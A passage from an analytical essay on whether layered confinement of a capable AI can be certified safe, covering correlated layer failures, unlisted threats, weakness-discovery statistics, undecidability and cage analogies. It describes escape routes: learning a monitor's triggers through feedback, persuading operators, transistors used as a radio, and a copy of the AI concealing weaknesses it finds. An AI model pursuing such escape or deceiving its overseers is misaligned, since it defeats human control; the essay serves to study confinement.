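where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. An outsider who sees the published bit learns nothing, because *r* makes it equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *a* and *b* are. Now suppose an engineer connects the secret line carrying *r* to the input for *b*. This looks harmless, since both are secret. But the device now publishes

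*a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r* = *a*,

and anyone outside can read the secret. The device works exactly as before, and no test of the device by itself could have found the leak, because there wasn't one until the engineer added the wire.

The wire creates feedback, in which something that leaves the device comes back to it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for connecting them safely with feedback. McLean (1994) studied a wider range of security properties in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* and found that most survive when one system simply passes its output to the next, but that feedback generally causes problems. A few stricter properties, including restrictiveness, survive feedback as well. McCullough (1990) recommended restrictiveness in *A hookup theorem for multilevel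 security*, partly because restrictive systems remain secure when connected.

Designers can address this problem by drawing a diagram of everything that passes between the layers and looking for loops. In the laboratory, the largest loop would run from the AI's answers to the staff and back through their next question, and the fixed list of questions removes it. Another loop might appear if a monitor slowed the AI down whenever its behaviour looked suspicious, because the AI could learn what the monitor detects by watching its own speed. The AI would learn much less from a monitor that only records, or that shuts it down for good.

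These theorems cover information flows in a formal model. They don't apply directly to a locked door or a persuasive answer, but they show that designers can't certify a stack by certifying each layer separately.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the same situations are hard for every layer. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed this assumption. They supposed that designers build layer A by one method and layer B by another, so that each has its own chance of failing in a given situation. The formula becomes

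P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if situations that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if those situations tend to be easier for B, in which case the two layers together do better than they would if they failed independently.

The improvement can be enormous. Suppose each of the laboratory's four layers still fails half the time in 1% of situations and once in 1,000 otherwise, but that the 1% is different for each layer. No layer is any better than before. The chance that all four fail is now

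4 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001³ + 0.96 × 0.001⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 2 in 100 billion, compared with 6 in 10,000 when the weaknesses coincided. An AI that can choose its situation gains little from this freedom, because three of the layers are strong wherever it goes. Its chance is at most 0.5 × 0.001³, or one in two billion.

This is the best reply to the pessimistic results above, and it applies fairly well to the laboratory, whose four layers are different kinds of safeguard rather than four attempts at the same program. A bug in the emulator doesn't weaken a shielded wall, and an argument that would persuade a tired operator affects neither. Even for software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini regard Eckhardt and Lee's model as an extreme case, because the problems that are hard for one method always differ somewhat from those that are hard for another.

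Designers may not be able to count on negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from another experiment's data. In a later review, however, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Using different methods can also have drawbacks. If the second method is much worse than the first, a pair of layers built by both may fail more often than a pair built by the better method alone. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Airbus used deliberately different versions of flight-control software in several of its aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers,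 and that communication helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies did use more than one kind of processor.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make layers differ, which they tentatively call separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity. Separation keeps layers away from common causes of failure, for instance by storing backups in another building with its own power supply. Forced diversity requires designers to use different methods or components, such as an emulator and a monitor from unrelated suppliers. In tailored diversity, designers identify the threats most likely to get through the other layers and make the next layer especially strong against them.

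Layers that would fail separately under one threat can fail together under another. Littlewood and Strigini's example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses. Destroying all 13 buildings would take attackers about 13 times the effort of destroying one. But if all the servers ran software with the same flaw, attackers who had broken into one could break into the rest with hardly any extra effort. Worse, if corrupted data on one server could spread to the others, 13 servers would give attackers 13 ways in. A laboratory that keeps several copies of its AI's logs should likewise check whether an attacker has to alter all of them or only the one that the staff read.

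### One team, one threat model

Tailored diversity is the most promising of the three for a small stack. But designers can tailor a layer only to threats they know about, and a single team would plan all four layers using the same threat model.

One oversight could cancel most of the benefit. Suppose the four layers have separate weaknesses, but the team missed one kind of situation that arises once in 100,000 attempts and defeats all of them. The chance that all four fail rises from 2 in 100 billion to at least 1 in 100,000, nearly 500,000 times higher. The tests wouldn't reveal the oversight if the team had based them on the same threat model.

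Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar dependence in self-driving cars. Some designs add a safety system that checks the main system's planned actions and can override them. The two systems may use different software, but in several proposals both rely on the same internal picture of the road. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, that picture omits the person, and the safety system approves the action that hits them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the safety system separate perception, perhaps with a simpler picture containing only "objects" to avoid. They also recommend a conventionally engineered emergency backup that uses no AI, such as automatic braking. They call it "simplistic" to multiply the failure rates of diverse AI systems, because some situations are hard to interpret and may defeat every component at once.

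The laboratory's threat model lists the routes it expects a threat to take. Layers of different kinds are more likely than similar ones to block an unlisted route by accident, but the team can't estimate how much more likely.

Ordinary quality control can make the layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If the staff run one set of tests on every layer and repair whatever fails, every layer will be left with the same kinds of fault, the ones those tests can't detect. Knight and Leveson avoided this by using different acceptance tests for each program. The laboratory could do the same by having a different person write the tests for each layer.

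It could also hire a second team to write its own threat model without seeing the original. This should help, though probably less than the staff would expect, because Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to lists of threats too. The two teams would probably have read the same papers on covert channels, just as students at two universities had learned the same geometry. Suppose each team overlooks 10% of the possible routes. If their oversights were independent, both would overlook only 1%. But if half of the routes each team overlooks are ones that nobody in the field would think of, both teams overlook at least 5%, and adding more teams from the same field can't bring the figure below that. A physicist, a locksmith or a professional fraudster might add more to the list than another group of computer security experts.

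Separate teams would also face Boeing's problem. If the people building the emulator assume that the sealed computer has no writable firmware, and the people choosing the computer assume that the emulator will protect it, neither group protects the firmware. One compromise is for the teams to write their threat models separately and compare them before anyone builds a layer. The comparison would show some of what each team missed, and the staff could then ask who is responsible for each attack route on the combined list.

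## How to reckon with threats nobody has listed

The laboratory's threat model can contain only threats that somebody thought of, however many teams contribute to it. Threats that nobody thought of are called unknown unknowns. The staff can't give each one its own probability, since they would have to think of it first. But they can try to estimate the combined risk from all of them, either from how often analyses like theirs are wrong or from how often their tests still find new weaknesses.

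### Unimagined threats and dismissed threats

A safety analysis can also leave out something the analysts knew about. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a historical example of each kind of omission.

The physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and how it conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. One thing missing from his calculation was the heat from radioactive decay. Nobody had discovered radioactivity yet, so no reviewer could have pointed out the omission.

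The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The designers understood the physics, but they left the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model, and those reactions turned out to supply most of the energy. A reviewer who had asked what the lithium-7 would do might have prevented the mistake.

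The laboratory can look for mistakes like the one at Castle Bravo by recording every threat it rules out and why, then asking an outsider to challenge the reasons. The tsunami at Fukushima and the timing channels that seL4's proof excluded could both have appeared in such a record. But the laboratory can't record threats that nobody has thought of, as in Kelvin's case.

Many threats fall between these two. The staff may list "unknown flaw in the emulator" without knowing of any particular flaw. They have imagined the kind of threat, but the entry doesn't help them judge how likely such a flaw is or which other layers it would also defeat.

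### If the analysis is wrong

Suppose the staff's analysis puts the chance of escape at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a figure like this is only the chance of escape *if the analysis is sound*. Let *X* mean that the AI escapes, *A* that the analysis is sound, and ¬*A* that it isn't. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)·P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)·P(¬*A*),

where P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* given *A*. The staff have calculated P(*X*|*A*), but they need P(*X*).

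Say there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a 10% chance that the AI escapes if it does. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. This is a thousand times the stated risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the staff spent another year improving the layers until their analysis gave one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand. Halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

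Doubt about a tiny risk estimate nearly always raises it. If the staff calculate a risk of one in a million, the true risk can be much higher but only very slightly lower. If they calculate a risk of 50%, a flaw could equally well mean that the true risk is lower.

The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of flaw. A threat nobody imagined, a threat somebody wrongly dismissed and a misplaced decimal point all count towards P(¬*A*). To make this easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an analysis into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. If the laboratory's theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, its model a 99% chance given the theory, and its arithmetic a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all three are good enough is

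0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.984,

which leaves a 1.6% chance of a flaw.

### Where the numbers come from

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often careful analyses are wrong. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. The 1% in the example is therefore a reasonable guess, though perhaps too low for a new kind of analysis that few people have reviewed.

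Physicists who assessed a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, faced a similar problem. They calculated that the chance of it creating a hypothetical form of matter that could consume the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 0.01% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk they had calculated.

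The argument did have a gap. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of natural particle collisions, but even if such disasters were common, anyone assessing the risk would be on a planet that had survived. Nobody corrected this until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

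So a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and P(*X*|¬*A*) may be far below 1. It is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. A flaw in the collider's physics argument causes a disaster only if nature works in the dangerous way, but a flaw in the laboratory's confinement argument may matter whenever the AI can find it, and a capable AI trying to escape would search for one. A value of 10% therefore seems plausible for the laboratory, though nobody has data to support it.

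The result depends heavily on these guesses. With a 0.1% chance of a flaw and a 1% chance of escape if there is one, the total risk is about 11 in a million. With 10% and 50%, it is 5%, more than 4,000 times as high. The formula is therefore a poor way to estimate the true risk, but it gives good reason to reject the stated one, which is 11 times too low even on the optimistic guesses. The same reasoning applies with more force to smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that such an estimate is wrong must be enormously greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

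A second, independent argument can reduce the risk considerably. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any the collider produced would decay almost at once. In case that was wrong, they added that black holes that did not decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. In case that was also wrong, they argued that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

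If the laboratory had two analyses, each enough to establish the one-in-a-million figure and each with an independent 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only one case in 10,000. The total risk would fall from one in a thousand to about 11 in a million. But analyses can share flaws, just as layers can. If half of the flaws in one analysis also appeared in the other, the second analysis would only halve the risk.

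### Counting weaknesses found once

The staff can also learn something about unlisted threats from their own tests. Suppose testers make 200 separate trial attacks on the confinement, each of which reveals one weakness or none. Some weaknesses turn up again and again, but 12 of them turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next trial reveals a new weakness at about

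12/200 = 6%.

Testers can use the weaknesses they have found to learn about those they haven't. Exactly 12 of the 200 trials found a weakness that no other trial found. A trial that came last would have revealed something new only if it was one of these 12, so a trial picked at random has a 12 in 200 chance of being one that would have done so.

More formally, let *p* be the chance that a single trial reveals a particular weakness. The average value of the estimate after *n* trials, and the average chance that the next trial finds something new, are

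Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ and Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where each sum runs over all the weaknesses, found or not. The two are nearly equal, and the estimate is on average slightly too high. The staff don't need to know how many weaknesses exist or how common each one is.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to some software to see what goes wrong. Ecologists had already developed statistics for estimating how many species in a rainforest they had missed, and Böhme treated the behaviours of the software as species. If 6 of the laboratory's weaknesses turned up exactly twice, one of these methods estimates that at least

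12² / (2 × 6) = 12

weaknesses remain undiscovered. Another predicts that a further 200 trials would lower the chance of a new discovery from 6% to about 2%. The staff could use such figures to decide whether more testing was worth the cost. When Böhme checked several of these methods on six real programs, using more than eight months of computing, they were reasonably accurate.

Two hundred trials are not many, however. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a mathematical guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common the different weaknesses are. With 95% confidence, the error after *n* trials is at most

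1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*).

With 200 trials, the guarantee only limits the error to about 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 42%. The usual error is probably much smaller, but the staff would need around 257,000 trials to guarantee an error of at most one point.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same fraction as a cautious upper bound for deciding when to release software. The fraction is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples.

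### When the AI searches differently

More trials would improve the estimate, but it would still describe only what these testers are likely to find. The 6% is the chance that *another trial like the first 200* finds something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly note that the same fraction means something different when an automated fuzzer generates the inputs than when ordinary people do, because the two run into different defects.

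For each weakness in the laboratory's precautions, let *p* be the chance that a tester's trial reveals it, and *q* the chance that one of the AI's attempts does. The chance that a tester's next trial reveals a new weakness is the sum of *p* over all the undiscovered weaknesses, and the chance that the AI's next attempt does is the sum of *q* over the same weaknesses. The tests provide an estimate of the first sum but no information about the second.

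Suppose the testers would try a particular attack once in a million trials. It contributes 0.0001 percentage points to their 6%. If the AI understands the hardware well enough to try that attack first, its chance of finding an unlisted weakness on the first attempt is 100%. The difference could be even greater for a cognitively uncontainable AI, one whose possible strategies people can't all foresee.

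According to *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), the estimate applies only to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the tester's. It also covers only weaknesses that the tester can reach and recognize. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a fault that only a low battery causes, and testers who watch for crashes may not notice that an attack gained extra privileges. Similarly, Bird and Layzell's automatic scoring gave good marks to circuits that were really radios, which Layzell discovered when he looked at them with an oscilloscope.

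The estimate is still useful as a warning. If human testers find something new in 6% of trials, the threat model is incomplete, and a more capable searcher would probably find more. A low figure gives little reassurance, since it may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas.

### No general test for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can determine in every case whether an AI would do harm, so the staff can't count on such a program to spare them from listing threats. A perfect test for harm could also be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

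Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show the difficulty more directly with a hypothetical program that contains a copy of the checker. The program runs the checker on itself, then misbehaves if it passes and behaves perfectly if it fails, so the checker is wrong about it either way.

To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, so that predicting its behaviour would mean predicting every program's. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It adds that the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure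 can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since become good evidence for this reply. A busy beaver is the program that does the most work before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple idealized computer. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2021 nobody knew which program was the busy beaver even among those with five internal states, because about 40 of them had resisted analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably thought that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse than these tiny programs.

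Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the question in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* by sorting 181,385,789 machines into those that stop and those that don't. They handled nearly all of the machines with several methods that each worked on a large family, and proved the remaining 13 individually. A computer checked the whole proof. In 1990 a leading researcher had predicted that nobody would ever prove this result. But the difficulty rises quickly with size. The team already knew of six-state machines that they expected to be mathematically hard to analyse, and any modern AI is far more complicated.

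Designers can also avoid Turing's obstacle by limiting how long the AI runs. If the staff always switch it off after an hour, they don't need to know whether it would ever finish on its own. Melo and colleagues recommend a forced stop for this reason, and also suggest building systems from parts already proved safe. In one of their designs, a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

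This would work if someone could write the judge. A judge can easily check that the laboratory's AI has answered "yes", "no" or "undetermined". To check that the answer is harmless, it would have to predict what people would do with it, including how they would act on the false "yes" about the vaccine. A proof covers only the harms in its definition of harm, just as the proof about seL4 covers only the channels in its hardware model. The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that even when a computer has checked an AI-written proof, human experts often still have to check that the theorem states what people wanted to know.

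The definition can therefore still leave out threats that nobody has listed. The theorem doesn't make the laboratory's confinement hopeless, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate check might have an arbitrarily small error rate. But even with a proof about a particular system, the staff still don't know how likely it is that they have missed something.

### Old weaknesses in trusted cryptography

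In December 2026 it emerged that AI had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography that experts had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company had discovered such flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency advisory confirming that the discoveries affect some systems "currently in use".

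People trust cryptography partly because many experts have tried to break it. The joint statement describes this as best practice: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." But such a record, like the 200 trial attacks, is a good guide to what similar people would find next and a much poorer guide to what a different kind of searcher would find.

Cryptographers knew that somebody might discover a new mathematical attack, but they could not tell from this which system was weak or how weak it was. The threat was therefore closer to the laboratory's "unknown flaw in the emulator" than to a kind of threat nobody had imagined.

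The case is limited as evidence about confinement because the models were not trying to escape, and researchers were deliberately testing their ability to break cryptography. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives more detail about an earlier case. It describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

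These discoveries could also help designers. The companies found the December weaknesses before releasing the models, told the US government, and are moving their systems to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes Green, who hopes that, in the best case, AI attacks will give people real confidence in the mathematical problems that withstand them. A laboratory could similarly have an AI attack its layers of precautions before relying on them.

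The best tester would search for weaknesses the way the confined AI would, and the closest match is a copy of that AI. However, if the AI wants to escape, its copy has a reason not to report what it finds. A different model may be more trustworthy, but its failure to find a weakness is weaker evidence that the confined AI would also fail. The laboratory would probably want to use both, and should give much more weight to a weakness that either one reports than to a report that there are none.

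It also matters how quickly people can respond. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the measure of readiness is now the ability to change algorithms, rather than faith in any one of them. Even though they are hurrying, Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant encryption until the first half of 2027. The laboratory has an advantage because it can switch the AI off while it replaces a faulty layer. It should also check how many layers use the same cryptography. If one algorithm protects the logs, the backups and the emulator's updates, a single mathematical discovery could weaken all three.

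### Would this condemn every safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bridge engineers also list threats, and they can't prove the lists are complete. If incomplete lists discredit the laboratory's safety case, they may seem to discredit every bridge, medicine and lift as well.

As the objection says, no safety case rules out unlisted threats, but engineers usually have evidence that doesn't depend on a list. Suppose 100,000 similar bridges have stood for ten years, and one has collapsed. The collapse rate is about one in a million per bridge per year, which includes collapses from causes nobody thought of. A laboratory that confines the first AI of its kind has no such record. Bridges also don't search for their own weak points, as an AI might, so decades may pass before conditions arise that make an engineer's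 oversight matter.

The formula mainly undermines safety cases that claim a very small risk on the basis of a single argument. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a flaw and a 10% chance of disaster if there is one. A stated risk of 5% becomes 5.05%, which would hardly change anyone's decision, while a stated risk of one in a billion becomes one in a thousand.

Whether the extra risk matters depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues note that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same chance of a house fire does not. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely disprove that this would destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the risks cancel out. The laboratory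 can't use this answer, because there is a plausible mechanism by which switching on a capable AI could lead to its escape, but no plausible mechanism by which leaving it off could do so.

Leaving the AI off may still do harm, for example if a disease goes uncured, so the staff have to choose even if their estimates are poor. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities from experts are unavoidable in such cases, because doing nothing is also a choice. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident in practice that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt only that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

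Ord and colleagues' argument could of course be flawed too, and they apply their own formula to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take stated risks at face value. The laboratory's total would then be

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. This is still about 100 times the stated risk.

A safety case can pass this test if its claim is weaker and rests on more than one argument. If the staff decided that the answers were worth a one-in-10,000 risk of escape, they would need to bring P(*X*|¬*A*)·P(¬*A*) down to about that level. A 1% chance that the analysis is wrong would be acceptable if the AI had only a 1% chance of escaping in that case. To justify the second figure, the staff would need precautions that are likely to work even against threats their analysis has missed.

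## The comparison with a less capable species

Suppose a troop of chimpanzees wanted to hold a human and had the skill to build a cage. They would design it around what chimpanzees do in cages, with bars too thick for the strongest of them to bend, a roof to stop climbers, and nothing within arm's reach. They might then test it by shutting their best escapers inside for a month. If none got out, the threat model would look complete to the troop.

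The human might copy the key, make a tool, or bribe a guard with food. With a radio, the human could call for help from people the chimpanzees had never seen. The chimpanzees could not have put radio on their list, and a month of tests by other chimpanzees would not have shown them that anything was missing.

People use this comparison to support the claim that a more capable system may find an escape route its designers missed. They need a comparison because nobody can give a direct example of a route that no human could think of, as describing one would require thinking of it.

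### Gorillas, mice and small children

The best-known version, which doesn't involve a cage, is the "gorilla problem" that the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes the passage. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

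*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the same argument without the gorilla comparison. Intelligence gives people power over other species, and people are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power over these systems forever. This is a reason to worry about more capable machines in general, but it provides little evidence about whether confinement would work, since the gorillas never tried to confine humans.

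The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith similarly advises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should be careful about building humans. But he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control, and Carlsmith thinks it is debatable whether intelligence is the best explanation of humans' control.

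Other writers describe a prison. Barrat, in *Our Final Invention*, asks readers to imagine waking up in one guarded by talking mice. The prisoner could offer the mice a recipe for a cheese torte, or protection from the cats, who are probably building their own superintelligence. In a 2019 *Guardian* article, excerpted on Slashdot, the prison's builders are "a bunch of blind five-year-olds". In the physicist Max Tegmark's version, quoted by SuperSummary, a disease kills everyone over the age of five except the reader. Some kindergartners then lock the reader in a cell and ask for help in making humanity flourish. This prisoner has good reason to want to get out, even without ill will towards the guards.

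In the parable, chimpanzees capture and cage the last man alive, and discover that he peels bananas better than they do. One chimpanzee doubts that they should let him out, but another asks what harm a fast banana peeler can do. The second chimpanzee judges the threat only by the job they have for the man.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) applies the comparison to a superintelligence with no internet connection and no loudspeakers, attended only by carefully trained staff. Alexander says that people who ask whether these layered precautions are secure enough are like lions trying to work out whether humans can make nuclear weapons.

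*On Controllability of AI* (2020) turns the comparison into a general rule that whoever is more intelligent will be in control. It finds no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. The rule is too strong. Prison guards hold some people who are cleverer than they are, usually for their full sentences, because they have walls and other guards to help them. The gap in ability between a guard and a prisoner is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, but prisons do suggest that a small advantage in intelligence is not enough to escape a well-built cell.

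### That Alien Message

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, humans are the confined intelligence. The story is set in a world where the average person is about as clever as a very bright person in ours. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People record each brightening as one symbol and each dimming as another, and have 4,194,304 bits when the changes stop after about seven weeks.

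The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups. People eventually conclude that the message is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives ten years later, with the objects in slightly different positions, and physicists start to work out the laws of motion in the senders' universe. Over the following millennia, people realize that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, who are trying to teach them the word "rock". They also become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer.

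The creatures turn out not to be very bright, so the humans pretend to be stupid too. They learn the creatures' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. By this point, three days have passed for the creatures since the first conversation, and half a billion years for the humans.

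In the story's stated moral about evidence, Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. One more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve. If he is right, a superintelligence in a simulated world with only a few clues would still discover the truth before long. But the story isn't evidence that he is right, because he decided what its physicists would discover.

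The humans in the story also have great advantages besides intelligence. They think about 60 billion times as fast as their captors, which gives them nearly 2,000 years for every second that passes outside. They also cooperate for half a billion years without anyone spoiling the plan. Their captors take few precautions. A cautious captor could have listed persuasion, internet access and suspicious parcels as threats, and a fixed list of questions would have prevented much of the plan. The captors' main mistake was misjudging how clever their captives were, and the story illustrates this mistake better than it illustrates a route that the captors could not have imagined.

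### Chess, tic-tac-toe and air conditioning

A captive can be unpredictable even if its captors have allowed for everything it can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. This is called Vingean unpredictability, after Vernor Vinge.

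Vingean unpredictability alone does not make a threat model incomplete. A beginner can't tell which move Deep Blue will choose, but can list every legal move, and Deep Blue's choice will be on that list. Similarly, a guard who has locked every door doesn't need to know which one the prisoner will try.

The argument against confinement assumes that the confined AI might do something its guards have not anticipated. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if an observer can't foresee all its possible strategies. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the environment it acts in. Even a perfect player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. But the computer that plays the game is part of a much larger world. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors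 as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The radio step has a partial precedent in Layzell's evolved circuits, which became radio receivers but did not transmit.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win with strategies that observers would not expect to work even if they saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. As *strong uncontainability* explains, an air conditioner depends on the relation between pressure and temperature and on electricity to drive a compressor. Even a person who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would have had no reason to think the machine would cool anything.

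One overlooked route is enough to defeat the laboratory's layers, even if everyone would understand it once it was pointed out, as with the fault in the emulated floppy drive. The chimpanzees probably overlook both routes of this kind and routes they couldn't understand even if shown them. A chimpanzee might well understand a bribe of food after seeing one, but not a radio.

A second team reviewing a threat model may add a route that is missing only because nobody thought of it. But if the AI is strongly uncontainable, a reviewer could read an accurate description of the route and still cross it off as harmless.

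The laboratory's rule that the AI may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" is an attempt to make confinement more like tic-tac-toe. According to *strong uncontainability*, this works only if the AI cannot exploit the complexity of human psychology and its remaining effects on the outside world give it too few options for any to be interesting. The entry leaves open whether, under the best conditions, anyone could be closer to 20% or 80% confident of having achieved this.

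Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that extreme confinement can work in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book about superintelligence. Developers could bury the computer in a dozen metres of concrete and never go near it, but the AI would then be useless. If the AI may speak to one person, Alice, and she follows its instructions for a technology she doesn't understand, the AI can act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking such an invention with trying to understand a machine built by advanced aliens who have a strong incentive to trick you.

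This is a real danger for detailed designs, which could contain the equivalent of an air conditioner. The danger is much smaller for one-word answers, because people would be acting on plans they had written themselves.

### Designers build the captive's world

A laboratory more or less creates its AI on purpose, chooses what it learns, and builds the world it operates in, whereas chimpanzees did none of these things for humans. The laboratory can also copy the AI, stop it halfway through a calculation, restore last week's version, and test a new barrier on a thousand copies before relying on it. Carlsmith notes that humans will be able to control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents and how much power they give them.

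The caged human also has advantages that the AI may lack. A key is useful only to someone with hands, and nobody can make a radio from bare earth and bars. Much of what humans can do depends on tools and knowledge that other humans produced. The *Superintelligence FAQ* raises this difficulty itself, with the example of a single human who meets a pack of lions, has no materials for building technology, and "is going to get ripped to shreds". It answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilization around it to manipulate. But that answer assumes the AI can reach civilization, which the laboratory's layers are supposed to prevent.

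This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, because it lets the laboratory find and close far more routes than the chimpanzees could. However, the laboratory didn't build the AI's whole world. It bought the processors, the power supply and most of the software from other people, who didn't know everything about them either. The chimpanzees in the banana parable are in a similar position, because they use a cage that Neanderthals left behind.

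The AI's abilities come from training rather than being written in one by one, and the developers find out what they are by testing. The staff therefore have a lot of control over the AI but a less complete understanding of what it can do with its surroundings. They can use that control to close some escape routes, but it doesn't show them whether they have identified every route.

### Guards who know physics

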